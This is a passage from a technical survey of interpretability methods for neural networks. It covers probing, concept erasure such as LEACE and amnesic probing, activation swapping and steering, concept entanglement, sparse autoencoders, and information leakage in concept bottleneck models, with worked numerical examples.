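Baker and colleagues give better reasons for this position. When a rat looks for food in a maze, its brain activity may carry information about the texture of the walls. The texture doesn't help it find the way, but it would help if the rat tried to climb out. If representation required use, the rat would begin to represent the texture only when it started climbing, although the information was there all along. Engineers adapting a network to a new task also need to know what information is available, whatever the network did with it before. This view can also allow for error. If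 a brain region has the task of detecting faces and responds to an electrical socket as it does to a face, one can call that a misrepresentation without tracing its effect on behaviour.

The opposing view is that information is too common to explain anything. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, but few people would call it a representation of excitement. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but the map helps a driver because of what it shows about the streets. Yetman therefore proposes four conditions that together are enough for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

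Harding also requires that a representation can be wrong, because representations should help explain failures as well as successes. Suppose BERT misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that its activations misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb, which requires that an internal state can be wrong about the word. Researchers can test this explanation by changing the activations to indicate a noun and checking whether the classification improves.

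Yetman rejects Harding's requirement that error be possible, arguing that misrepresentation need not lead to failure. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else still works for a driver who stays on the highways. But that map is still wrong about the side streets, so the example is a better argument against linking every error to a failure than against requiring that error be possible. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe one way to ground the idea of error in a network. Training selects internal states for their effects, which gives those states a function that they can fail to perform.

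Both sides can agree that a probe measures what information a network contains, and that whether the network uses that information is a separate question. A probe can reasonably be enough for people who want to reuse the network, but people who want to explain or correct its behaviour also need to know whether the network uses the information.

Harding also describes an ideal test of use, which real methods only approximate. The test would reduce the information about the concept that later layers could extract by any plausible method, and leave information about other properties nearly unchanged. The output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If erasing grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using number. If the model instead switches to "was" 99%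 of the time and "were" 1%, the intervention has damaged something else.

### Erasing a concept

The simplest way to erase a concept is to fit a linear probe and remove the direction it reads. If the probe's weights are w, this replaces the activations x with

x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w,

so the probe's weighted sum is zero for every input. Other directions may still predict the concept, however. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore repeats the step, in a method called iterative nullspace projection. It fits a new probe to what remains, removes that probe's direction too, and continues until probes can no longer predict the concept.

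Suppose a layer produces two activations, h₁ and h₂, for each of four chess positions. A capturable queen raises both activations by 2, while an unrelated property, such as whether the position has many pieces, changes only h₁.

| Position | Queen can be captured | Original | After one projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | yes | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| L | yes | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
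| M | no | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| N | no | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) | (−2, 0) |

The best linear probe uses only h₂, so the first projection sets h₂ to zero. But the "yes" positions still have a higher average h₁ than the "no" positions, and a cutoff at h₁ = 2 classifies three of the four correctly. A second projection removes h₁, which leaves all four positions at (0, 0) and also erases the information about the number of pieces. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each projection shrinks the activations, which approach zero after enough steps.

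*LEACE* (2023) does better by using the theorem that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, and the average of that sum over a group equals the weighted sum of the group's average activations. So if the groups have equal averages, every linear probe gives them the same average reading.

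The method therefore makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that separates the averages, and reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to

r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · δ)] δ,

where μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and w = Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, μ = (0, 0), δ = (2, 2) and w = (0, 2). The formula then subtracts (h₂, h₂) from each point. K and M end up with identical activations, as do L and N, so no probe of any kind can recover the concept. The number of pieces is still readable from h₁.

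The total squared change to the four points is 8 with LEACE and 24 with the two projections. Removing δ directly, without rescaling, would also equalize the averages, with a change of 16. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this simpler method on gender in word vectors. One projection prevented linear prediction of gender about as well as 35 repeated ones, and disturbed the relations between other words less.

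### What erasure leaves behind and what it takes away

The theorem's guarantee covers measures of error such as the average squared error, but not every way of scoring a probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the "yes" and "no" examples have equal averages. Suppose three "yes" examples have readings of 1, 1 and −2, and three "no" examples all have readings of 0. Both averages are 0, but a cutoff at 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly.

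Non-linear information about the concept can also remain. In an exclusive-or pattern, the two groups already have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing, and a later non-linear layer could still recover the concept perfectly.

Erasure can also remove too much. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe is likely to rely on other features even when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Erasing the probe's direction can then leave part of the concept in place and destroy information that the network needs for its task. For example, the service probe from the previous section computed T + 0.8N. Projecting out its direction leaves N − 0.8T, so some information about both the service and the food survives.

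LEACE also has this problem. If good food predicts good service in the data, making service unpredictable requires removing some of the information about food as well. This is how the method is supposed to work, but a change in the network's output could then come from losing information about either service or food.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased a property from the last layer by repeated projection, had BERT predict words from what remained, and compared its accuracy with that after removing the same number of random directions. Without erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

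| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

Erasing the part of speech lowered accuracy far more than removing 264 random directions did, which is good evidence that the network uses something in the erased directions. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but erasing them did not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in an earlier layer. For grammatical relations, removing random directions was enough to destroy most of the network's accuracy, so the further drop from erasing the relations is hard to interpret. In a second experiment, in which BERT had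 to guess hidden words, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal, so the result is not evidence for or against BERT using grammatical relations.

The random control accounts for the number of directions removed but not for what other information they carry. Elazar and colleagues therefore added the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the final step. For part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the labels and some retraining made up for the damage. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, which suggests that the erasure had also removed unrelated information. The check is imperfect because retraining can also teach the network new ways to use the information that remains.

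### Swapping activations between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces a concept's value instead of deleting it:

1. Choose two inputs for which the concept has different values.
2. Run both through the network and record their activations at one layer.
3. Replace the part of the first input's activations that lies along the concept direction with the corresponding part from the second.
4. Let the later layers continue, and check whether the output changes as the new value of the concept would require.

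This test is more specific than erasure because in the last step the researcher predicts a particular new output. The researcher also doesn't have to choose how large a change to make, since the new value comes from a real input.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, applied such swaps to the language model GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". To do this, it tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. They found a direction corresponding to this order in the running total that all the layers read from and add to. When they replaced its value with the value from a sentence with the opposite order, the model chose the repeated name in about three quarters of cases, which would be expected if it used the direction to decide which name to avoid.

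They then found a second direction, inside a single layer, that also seemed to work. Swapping it removed nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name. But swapping all of that layer's internal activations, which include this direction, did not weaken the preference.

Swapping activations along a direction can change a network's output even when the network doesn't use the unit that represents the concept. Suppose a layer of a chess network has two units, with activations h₁ and h₂. h₁ is 1 when the queen can be captured and 0 otherwise, but it has no effect on later layers. h₂ is 0 in every real position, but the network would move its queen if h₂ rose above 0.3. A dangerous position then has activations (1, 0) and a safe one (0, 0). Swapping the part along the direction (1, 1) from the dangerous position into the safe one gives (0.5, 0.5), and the network moves its queen. Swapping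 the whole layer gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the network's move. The results differ because the direction mixes the two units, so a difference in h₁ raises h₂ to a value it never has in a real position.

Comparing the effect of a direction with the effect of its whole layer is a valuable check that takes little compute. If the direction's effect disappears when more of the real activations are present, it probably came from a pathway that is normally inactive.

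### Steering outside the normal range

Steering doesn't need a second input, so the researcher has to choose how strongly to steer. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a demonstration on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and others (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction that was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. They then fixed its activity at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model now answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," whereas it had previously said that it had none.

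Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the direction is "more than a passive correlate". It does support that claim, because a random malfunction probably wouldn't have produced this particular bridge. But reading a text that mentions the bridge doesn't make Claude believe it is a bridge, so the intervention didn't affect the output the way a change in the concept would. At ten times the normal maximum, the later layers also receive activations unlike any in training, so their response may be poor evidence of what the direction does at ordinary strength.

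Researchers can reduce this problem by testing a range of steering strengths, including values that real inputs produce, and by comparing the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. Baker and colleagues note that even then, a causal role alone doesn't determine what a state represents. A direction that makes a model write about San Francisco might represent the bridge, the city or famous landmarks in general. Steering can also change several concepts at once. Both issues arise in interpreting the effects of emotion vectors on Claude.

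Another approach measures the effect of tiny changes, as TCAV does. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a language model's prediction error depends on the directions that a probe uses. If these directions make up 1% of a layer's dimensions but account for 4% of the squared gradient, the error is four times as sensitive to them as to random directions. The paper scores this as log₂ 4 = 2, then subtracts the score for a probe fitted to random labels.

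One study followed 12 concepts through the training of two Pythia models. For 11 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger, sensitivity to the concept's direction first clearly peaked before decodability rose fastest. For parts of speech in the larger model, sensitivity later declined while the concept remained easy to decode. Probing only at the end of training would have missed this difference. But the decline doesn't show that the model stopped using parts of speech, because the sensitivity score is relative to the sensitivity in all other directions.

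### Used but not needed

A network can use a property that it doesn't need. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that if a network keeps its accuracy after someone suppresses a property, it doesn't need that property for the task. This result doesn't show whether the network uses the property. Suppose two activations both indicate that the queen can be captured, and the network moves the queen if either one is high. If someone erases the concept from one activation, the network still moves the queen because of the other, although it was using both.

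Later layers can also undo an edit, as they did when Li and colleagues edited only one layer of Othello-GPT. They can undo an erasure too, by recomputing the concept from information elsewhere in the network. *LEACE* therefore also describes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept from every layer in turn. This leaves the network fewer ways to recompute the concept, but it also does more damage to information correlated with it.

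If removing a concept from one part of a network does not change the network's output, that is weak evidence that the network does not use the concept, unless the researcher has also checked that the concept did not survive elsewhere or return in a later layer.

### Completeness against selectivity

An ideal intervention would change all the information about the target concept and none about anything else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these two aims completeness and selectivity. They estimate both with separate probes, one for the target and others for properties that the intervention should leave alone. Their measure of reliability is the harmonic mean,

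2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity),

which is high only if both are high. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.4 has a reliability of 0.55, while one that scores 0.65 on both has a reliability of 0.65.

For every method compared, including those that erase a concept and those that replace its value, stronger interventions changed the target concept more thoroughly but also disturbed other properties more. Non-linear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones, and the more reliable methods had larger effects on the models' outputs.

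If an intervention does not change the network's behaviour, the network may still be using the concept because the intervention left most of it in place. Researchers should therefore report completeness and selectivity alongside any change in behaviour. These scores also depend on probes, so they can miss information that the evaluation probes cannot detect.

### Auditing several concepts at once

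Running careful interventions for every concept that might influence a network would take a lot of work. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to narrow down which concepts to test, mainly for medical networks that may rely on shortcuts. ICON analyses all the labelled concepts together with the outcome that the network predicts, rather than fitting one probe per concept, and estimates how much of the variation in a layer each of them explains.

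ICON first finds a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It removes this pair and finds another, until new pairs add very little. Within each pair, it assigns variation that more than one concept could explain to the concept with the largest weight. Suppose there is only one pair, and sex alone explains 40% of a layer's variation, income alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 45%. If sex has the larger weight, ICON attributes 40% to sex and only the remaining 5% to income, and reports the other 55% as unexplained. Separate probes might have indicated that both concepts were important.

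Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images for which they could calculate the correct shares. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement, ICON's errors in the last two layers before the output were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON.

They also audited a skin-cancer classifier using images to which they had added the outline of a microscope lens. The classifier had never seen this mark in training, so it couldn't have learned to rely on the mark. As the researchers increased the correlation between the mark and melanoma in the audit images from 0.30 to 0.94, the share of total importance that linear probes assigned to the mark rose to as much as 12%. The share assigned by ICON stayed below 1% in the last two layers. When they trained other classifiers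 on images with the mark, the share of the output that ICON attributed to it rose to 43% as the shortcut became more common in training.

The most persuasive case is a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Linear probes identified sex, the outcome and several health-related concepts, while ICON identified mainly sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex was unrelated to binge drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of what it had learned was probably a shortcut. The retraining supports this conclusion more directly than the ICON score does.

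Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON's way of dividing shared variation is a convention. It reduces false alarms, but it can attribute the shared variation to the wrong concept if the one the network relies on has the smaller weight. The method also assumes linear representation and can't detect a concept that is missing from the list. Most importantly, it measures how much of a layer's variation a concept explains, but a small part of that variation may determine the output. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following up the concepts it selects with targeted tests, such as running the network on data where the suspected shortcut no longer works.

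## Entangled concepts: when one direction carries several

A network can store two concepts along overlapping directions, so a probe for one also responds to the other. This overlap, called entanglement, casts doubt on premise 4, because the second concept may account for part of the probe's score, and on premise 5, because steering the first concept may also change the second.

Suppose the direction for "red" is u = (1, 0) and the direction for "triangle" is v = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product, 0.6. Steering by adding 2u to an activation raises a probe's red reading by 2 and its triangle reading by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. With unit vectors, the change in the second concept's reading is always the step size times the cosine similarity.

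As with gender and language, a researcher who knows both directions can correct for this. Adding (1, −0.75) raises the red reading by 1 and leaves the triangle reading unchanged, since 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. This vector is 1.25 times as long as u. If the cosine between the two directions is c, the vector must be 1/√(1 − c²) times as long as u, which is 2.3 times for a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 times for 0.99. Steps this long can push the activations far outside their normal range. At a cosine of 1, no vector changes one reading without changing the other.

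### Three sources of entanglement

Some concepts exclude each other by definition. An object that is red all over cannot also be green or blue, whichever examples are chosen. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained networks on synthetic images and found that the concept activation vectors for different colours often pointed away from each other, so the vector for "red" also represented "not green" and "not blue".

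They attribute the negative similarities between colour directions to the network, but the comparison images could also produce them. Suppose a layer stores three colours separately, as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Comparison images with a random mix of these colours average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and subtracting that average from red gives a red direction of (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The directions for any two colours then have a cosine of −0.5. With k colours the cosine is −1/(k − 1), or −0.2 for six, which fits the weaker negative similarities that Nicolson and colleagues found when they used more colours.

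Other concepts are distinct but occurred together in the network's training data. For example, beards and neckties often appear together in a well-known collection of celebrity photos because both are common in pictures of men. A network trained on such photos may not learn to represent the two separately. A correlation in the probe's own training data is a different problem, because it can make the probe mix two concepts that the network stores separately.

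The remaining source of entanglement is a shortage of dimensions. A layer with d activations can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than d concepts if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. This works best when few concepts are active at once.

Five concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are 72° apart, like the points of a star. When only the first concept is active, with strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. A cutoff at 0.5 classifies all five correctly. But if the first and third concepts are both active at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while the second, which lies between them, reads 0.62. The same cutoff now misses both active concepts and detects one that is absent.

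Larger layers have much less interference. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, and a hundred other active concepts disturb a reading by about 0.1. Elhage and others (2022) found individual neurons that respond to several concepts because of this kind of compression. Nicolson and colleagues point out that this compression doesn't explain their results, because their networks had more neurons than concepts.

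### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognize combinations such as "striped triangles" in synthetic images of four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. They used three versions of the data. In the first, every colour could occur with every shape. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be green or blue. In the third, every red object was a triangle and every triangle was red.

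The vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as two vectors for "red" from different runs.

The researchers then computed TCAV scores in the first two versions for "striped triangles", a class that depends only on texture and shape. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In the second, "red" also scored high. Yet 2,374 of the 5,000 test images contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of these correctly. The researchers conclude that the network probably doesn't use colour for this class and that the high score for "red" is misleading.

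Because TCAV counts only signs, even a slight overlap can have this effect. If the output rose only along the triangle direction, a red direction with a cosine of just 0.1 to it would still score 1.

However, the correct classifications don't show that the network ignores colour. In the second version, every red object is a triangle, so the network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake on these images. It could still recognize green and blue triangles by their shape.

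The concept examples are also a problem because they contained only combinations that occur in the dataset. In the second version, every "red" example showed red triangles, so the probe could have learned to detect triangles even if the network represented colour and shape separately. In the third version, the examples for both "red" and "triangle" showed only red triangles, so the two vectors had to be similar.

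Striped red squares would help with both problems. If the second network classified them as striped triangles, it would be using colour. Fitting the red vector on red objects of every shape would show how much of the overlap comes from the network. As it stands, the experiment gives good reason not to take a high TCAV score at face value, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the network's training.

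### Layers that disagree and directions tied to a place

Nicolson and colleagues also found that a concept's apparent effect can depend on the layer. In one synthetic example, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although probes detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. In a standard photo classifier, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but no clear effect at earlier ones.

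They measured agreement between layers as |2(p − 0.5)|, where p is the share of layers at which the concept scores higher than random vectors. If six of eight layers agree, the result is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for the synthetic images and 0.87 for the photos, but 23% of individual results for the synthetic images and 14% for the photos were 0.5 or lower.

Results from two layers can differ in this way without either being wrong. Suppose the computation between the layers replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing, so no single shift in the later layer can match both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two vectors in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus one that repeats with a period equal to the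 first vector. They consider this unlikely in practice. Even after they optimized the second vector to match the first, some mismatch remained, so vectors for the same concept in different layers probably capture different aspects of it. They recommend testing several layers.

A direction can also combine a concept with its position in the image. The image classifiers in most of these experiments keep separate activations for different regions, so a vector has separate weights for each region. When all the examples had stripes on the left, the vector's largest weights were also on the left. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vector for stripes on the left scored high, while the one for stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors.

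A concept vector that also encodes position can be useful if the researcher wants to know whether position matters to the network, but it is misleading if its label is just "striped". Plotting the length of the vector's part for each image region shows whether it depends on position. Even when stripes covered the whole image, individual vectors weighted different regions more heavily depending on the random comparison images, but these differences averaged out over many runs.

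### Plausible scores for melanoma

Nicolson and colleagues tried these checks on a network they trained to detect melanoma in photos of skin lesions. They tested medical concepts, such as irregular blood vessels, and three possible shortcuts: a ruler in the photo, dark corners and dark borders.

Probes for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate with random photos as the comparison set. Using photos that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised this to between 60% and 75%. The resulting TCAV scores looked convincing because many were consistent across layers, and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as doctors would expect.

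But the vectors themselves looked wrong. The vector for regular blood vessels was more similar to the one for irregular vessels (0.11) than to any other, although the two concepts are opposites. The researchers suggest this happened because both vectors were computed using the same comparison photos. Suppose the averages for regular vessels, irregular vessels and no vessels are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the last from each of the others gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5, even though the first two averages have a cosine of 0.

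The pattern disappeared with random comparison photos, which supports this explanation and suggests the entanglement came from the probe's data rather than the network. But the probes were barely accurate with those photos. The researchers therefore decided neither set of vectors could support a claim about the medical concepts, even though many of the scores had been consistent and medically plausible.

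The probes for the shortcuts were 80% to 90% accurate, but the results for the ruler were inconclusive because its effect was positive at one layer and negative at another.

### Sparse autoencoders and known concepts

Sparse autoencoders are another way to look for separate concepts. They rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, and the number that multiplies each direction is called a feature. Training uses no concept labels, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the features match concepts they know.

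Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied four concepts in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 382,000 sentences labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They controlled the correlation between science and positive sentiment by repeating some examples more often. They trained probes and several kinds of autoencoder on these sentences but left the language models unchanged, so only the tools' training data varied.

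Mueller and colleagues first measured the mean correlation coefficient. For each label, such as "past tense", they found the feature that correlated most strongly with it, then averaged these correlations. The score is 1 if every label has a feature that correlates perfectly with it. Probes scored much higher than the autoencoders until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached about 0.9. The probes' scores stayed steady until that correlation reached 0.5, then declined. The score of an autoencoder trained on differences between pairs of sentences did not decline even when that correlation was 1. Mueller and colleagues recommend probes or other supervised methods when researchers already know which concepts to look for.

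A correlation can be low because a feature responds to several concepts or because a concept is spread over several features. To distinguish these cases, the researchers estimated how important each feature was for predicting each concept.

| | Tense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Feature 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

Disentanglement measures whether each feature is important for only one concept. A feature's score is 1 minus the entropy of its row of importances, with the row rescaled to add up to 1 and the entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1. Every feature in the table scores 1, while a feature equally important for both concepts would score 0. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns to measure whether each concept is captured by a single feature. Each concept here is spread evenly over two of the four features, so its completeness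 is 1 − log₄ 2 = 0.5.

Two further measures are informativeness, which is how accurately a probe can predict the concept from all the features together, and explicitness, which is how simple that probe can be.

The autoencoders scored high on everything except completeness. Most features tracked one concept, but a concept was usually spread over many features. When the researchers limited probes to a fixed number of features, performance usually levelled off at around ten, though with the simplest type of autoencoder it had not levelled off even at 50. Failing to find a single feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

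### Steering one feature, changing several concepts

If each feature tracks one concept, steering it should change only that concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by setting the best feature for each label to five times its normal maximum. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every label changed.

The intended label usually became more likely, but so did others. The researchers defined selectivity as the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the changes in the other concepts' labels. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlation in the data. With about eight other labels in the sum, a selectivity of 0.25 means the typical side effect was roughly half as large as the intended effect.

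They also measured independence, which compares how much a concept's own feature affects it with how much the other concepts' features do. Independence averaged between 0.23 and 0.76. Some concepts did much better on both measures, so they could be steered selectively.

Adding the separate effects of steering two features predicted their combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98, so the side effects did not come from complicated interactions between features. For example, if steering the science feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 0.4 and steering the sentiment feature raises them by 2, the predicted increase from steering both is 2.4. Mueller and colleagues call such features disjoint. A researcher might therefore be able to cancel a side effect by steering a second feature the other way, as the vector (1, −0.75) did for red and triangle.

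The cause of the side effects is less clear. They were similar at low and high correlations, so the data used to train the autoencoders is not the main cause. The feature that best detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output, but selectivity was generally slightly lower when the researchers chose features by their estimated effect on the output. Steering at five times the normal maximum may also have exaggerated the side effects, and the researchers measured them mainly with probes rather than in the generated text.

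### Networks built around named concepts

Researchers can build concepts into a network instead of searching for them after training. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "black wings", and then uses only these predictions to choose an answer, such as the species of a bird. A person can inspect the predicted concepts and correct mistakes.

A concept-based model's prediction for one concept can also carry information about other concepts or about the answer, which is called leakage. A hard model passes on only "yes" or "no" for each concept, while a soft model passes on a number, such as a probability. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) used a task in which the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. In their soft models, the number for the first concept also depended on the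 second concept and on the answer.

Suppose the number for the first concept is 0.9 when that concept is present. When it is absent, the number is 0.4 if the second concept is present and 0.1 if it isn't. With a cutoff at 0.5, the model is always right about the first concept. But the same number also determines the answer, which is "no" only when the number is 0.1.

Parisini and colleagues measure this with concepts-task leakage, which the benchmark described below writes as

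max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y)),

where c is the true concept, ĉ is the model's number for it and y is the correct answer. As before, H is uncertainty and I is shared information. If the two concepts are independent coin flips, H(y) is 0.81 bits. The true first concept provides 0.31 of these, or 38%, while the leaky number provides all of them, so the leakage is 0.62.

Information can also leak between concepts. The corresponding formula in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides the extra information that two predictions share, beyond what the true concepts share, by √(H(ĉ₁) × H(ĉ₂)). In the example, if the model predicts the second concept with a plain 0 or 1, the extra information is 0.5 bits and the leakage is 0.5/√(1.5 × 1) = 0.41.

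*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes a sufficient representation, which keeps all the information about a concept, from a minimal one, which contains nothing else. As with probes, high accuracy is evidence only that the representation is sufficient.

### How much leaks

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurement. One of its datasets, PartImageNet, has 158 object classes but only 40 concepts, which describe parts of the objects. Many classes share the same parts, so the concepts alone can't identify most of the classes.

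| Model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier given the true concepts | – | about 12% |
| Hard bottleneck models | 98% | 9–10% |
| Soft bottleneck models | 98–99% | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network | – | 77% |

The soft models did about 60 percentage points better than a classifier that received the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this kind of surplus. Legitimate uncertainty about the concepts can hardly explain such a large gap, because the models predicted nearly all of them correctly.

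The average leakage score per concept can be low even when the concepts together leak a lot. Identifying one of 158 equally common classes takes about 7.3 bits. If each of 40 concepts leaked 0.15 bits and none of that information overlapped, together they would leak 6 bits, but the average score would be 0.02 (0.15 divided by 7.3).

A low leakage score can also mean that the model doesn't use its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), three bottleneck designs had concepts-task leakage scores of 0.05 to 0.11, while a fourth scored 0.002. The paper explains that the fourth predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Each score comes from a single training run.

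Other tests remove the useful information from the concept labels. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used datasets in which the concepts were unrelated to the answer. A soft model was still highly accurate, but a hard model's accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the images and retrains the model. Like Hewitt and Liang's random tags, the shuffled labels show how well a model can do without meaningful labels. In its leakage tests, one existing design leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

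Even a hard model can learn concepts that are entangled through its training data. Alshami and colleagues tested models on synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute had been replaced with another. Most of the models had predicted the attributes of ordinary birds with at least 95% accuracy, but they scored only 28% to 34% at detecting the new attribute, which is below chance. They had probably memorized which attributes go with each species.

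### When leakage helps

Leakage makes corrections risky. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local tissue sample. If its concepts don't cover whether the cancer has spread, the number for tumour grade might also encode that. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is still desirable, because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. It defends "benign" leakage, in which each concept has its own part of the representation and the remaining information is stored elsewhere, so that correcting a concept leaves the rest intact.

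Espinosa Zarlenga tested a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 extra unnamed activations. Training penalized wrong answers when the named concepts were set to their true values. The model identified 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 48% for a model without leakage, and predicted the concepts about as well. Correcting its concept predictions also improved its answers.

For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models' final steps. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, which is about the overlap between two training runs of the model without leakage. This is evidence that the two models use the named concepts similarly, but 500 smaller weights can together still have a large influence. The 25-point gain in accuracy must come largely from information that the named concepts don't explain.

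This is a reasonable design if users know that the explanation is partial. It doesn't justify leakage between concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that controlled leakage about the answer can be useful, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable.

### Separate, redefine or report together

Data alone can't separate two concepts that always occur together, but Mueller and colleagues note that a few exceptions can be enough in theory. Researchers should therefore first look for the missing combinations, such as red squares or bearded men without neckties. If the network's responses to these distinguish the concepts, better examples may give separate directions. If not, the network may need retraining on more varied data.

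Another option is to adjust the directions after finding them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) pushes concept vectors, such as those for "beard" and "necktie", towards right angles with each other while trying to keep each one accurate. Steering with the adjusted vectors had less effect on correlated concepts.

Making two directions orthogonal doesn't guarantee that each carries only one concept. Suppose two independent concepts are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a layer stores their sum and their difference. These two numbers are uncorrelated, and their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, yet each number depends on both concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) likewise shows that uncorrelated dimensions can each encode several concepts. After adjusting a direction, researchers therefore need to test again which concepts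 it tracks and what changes when they steer along it.

If concepts are linked by definition, it is usually better to redefine them. For example, a researcher can treat colour as one concept with three values instead of testing for separate red, green and blue directions. The change from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" in Othello shows how much a better definition can help.

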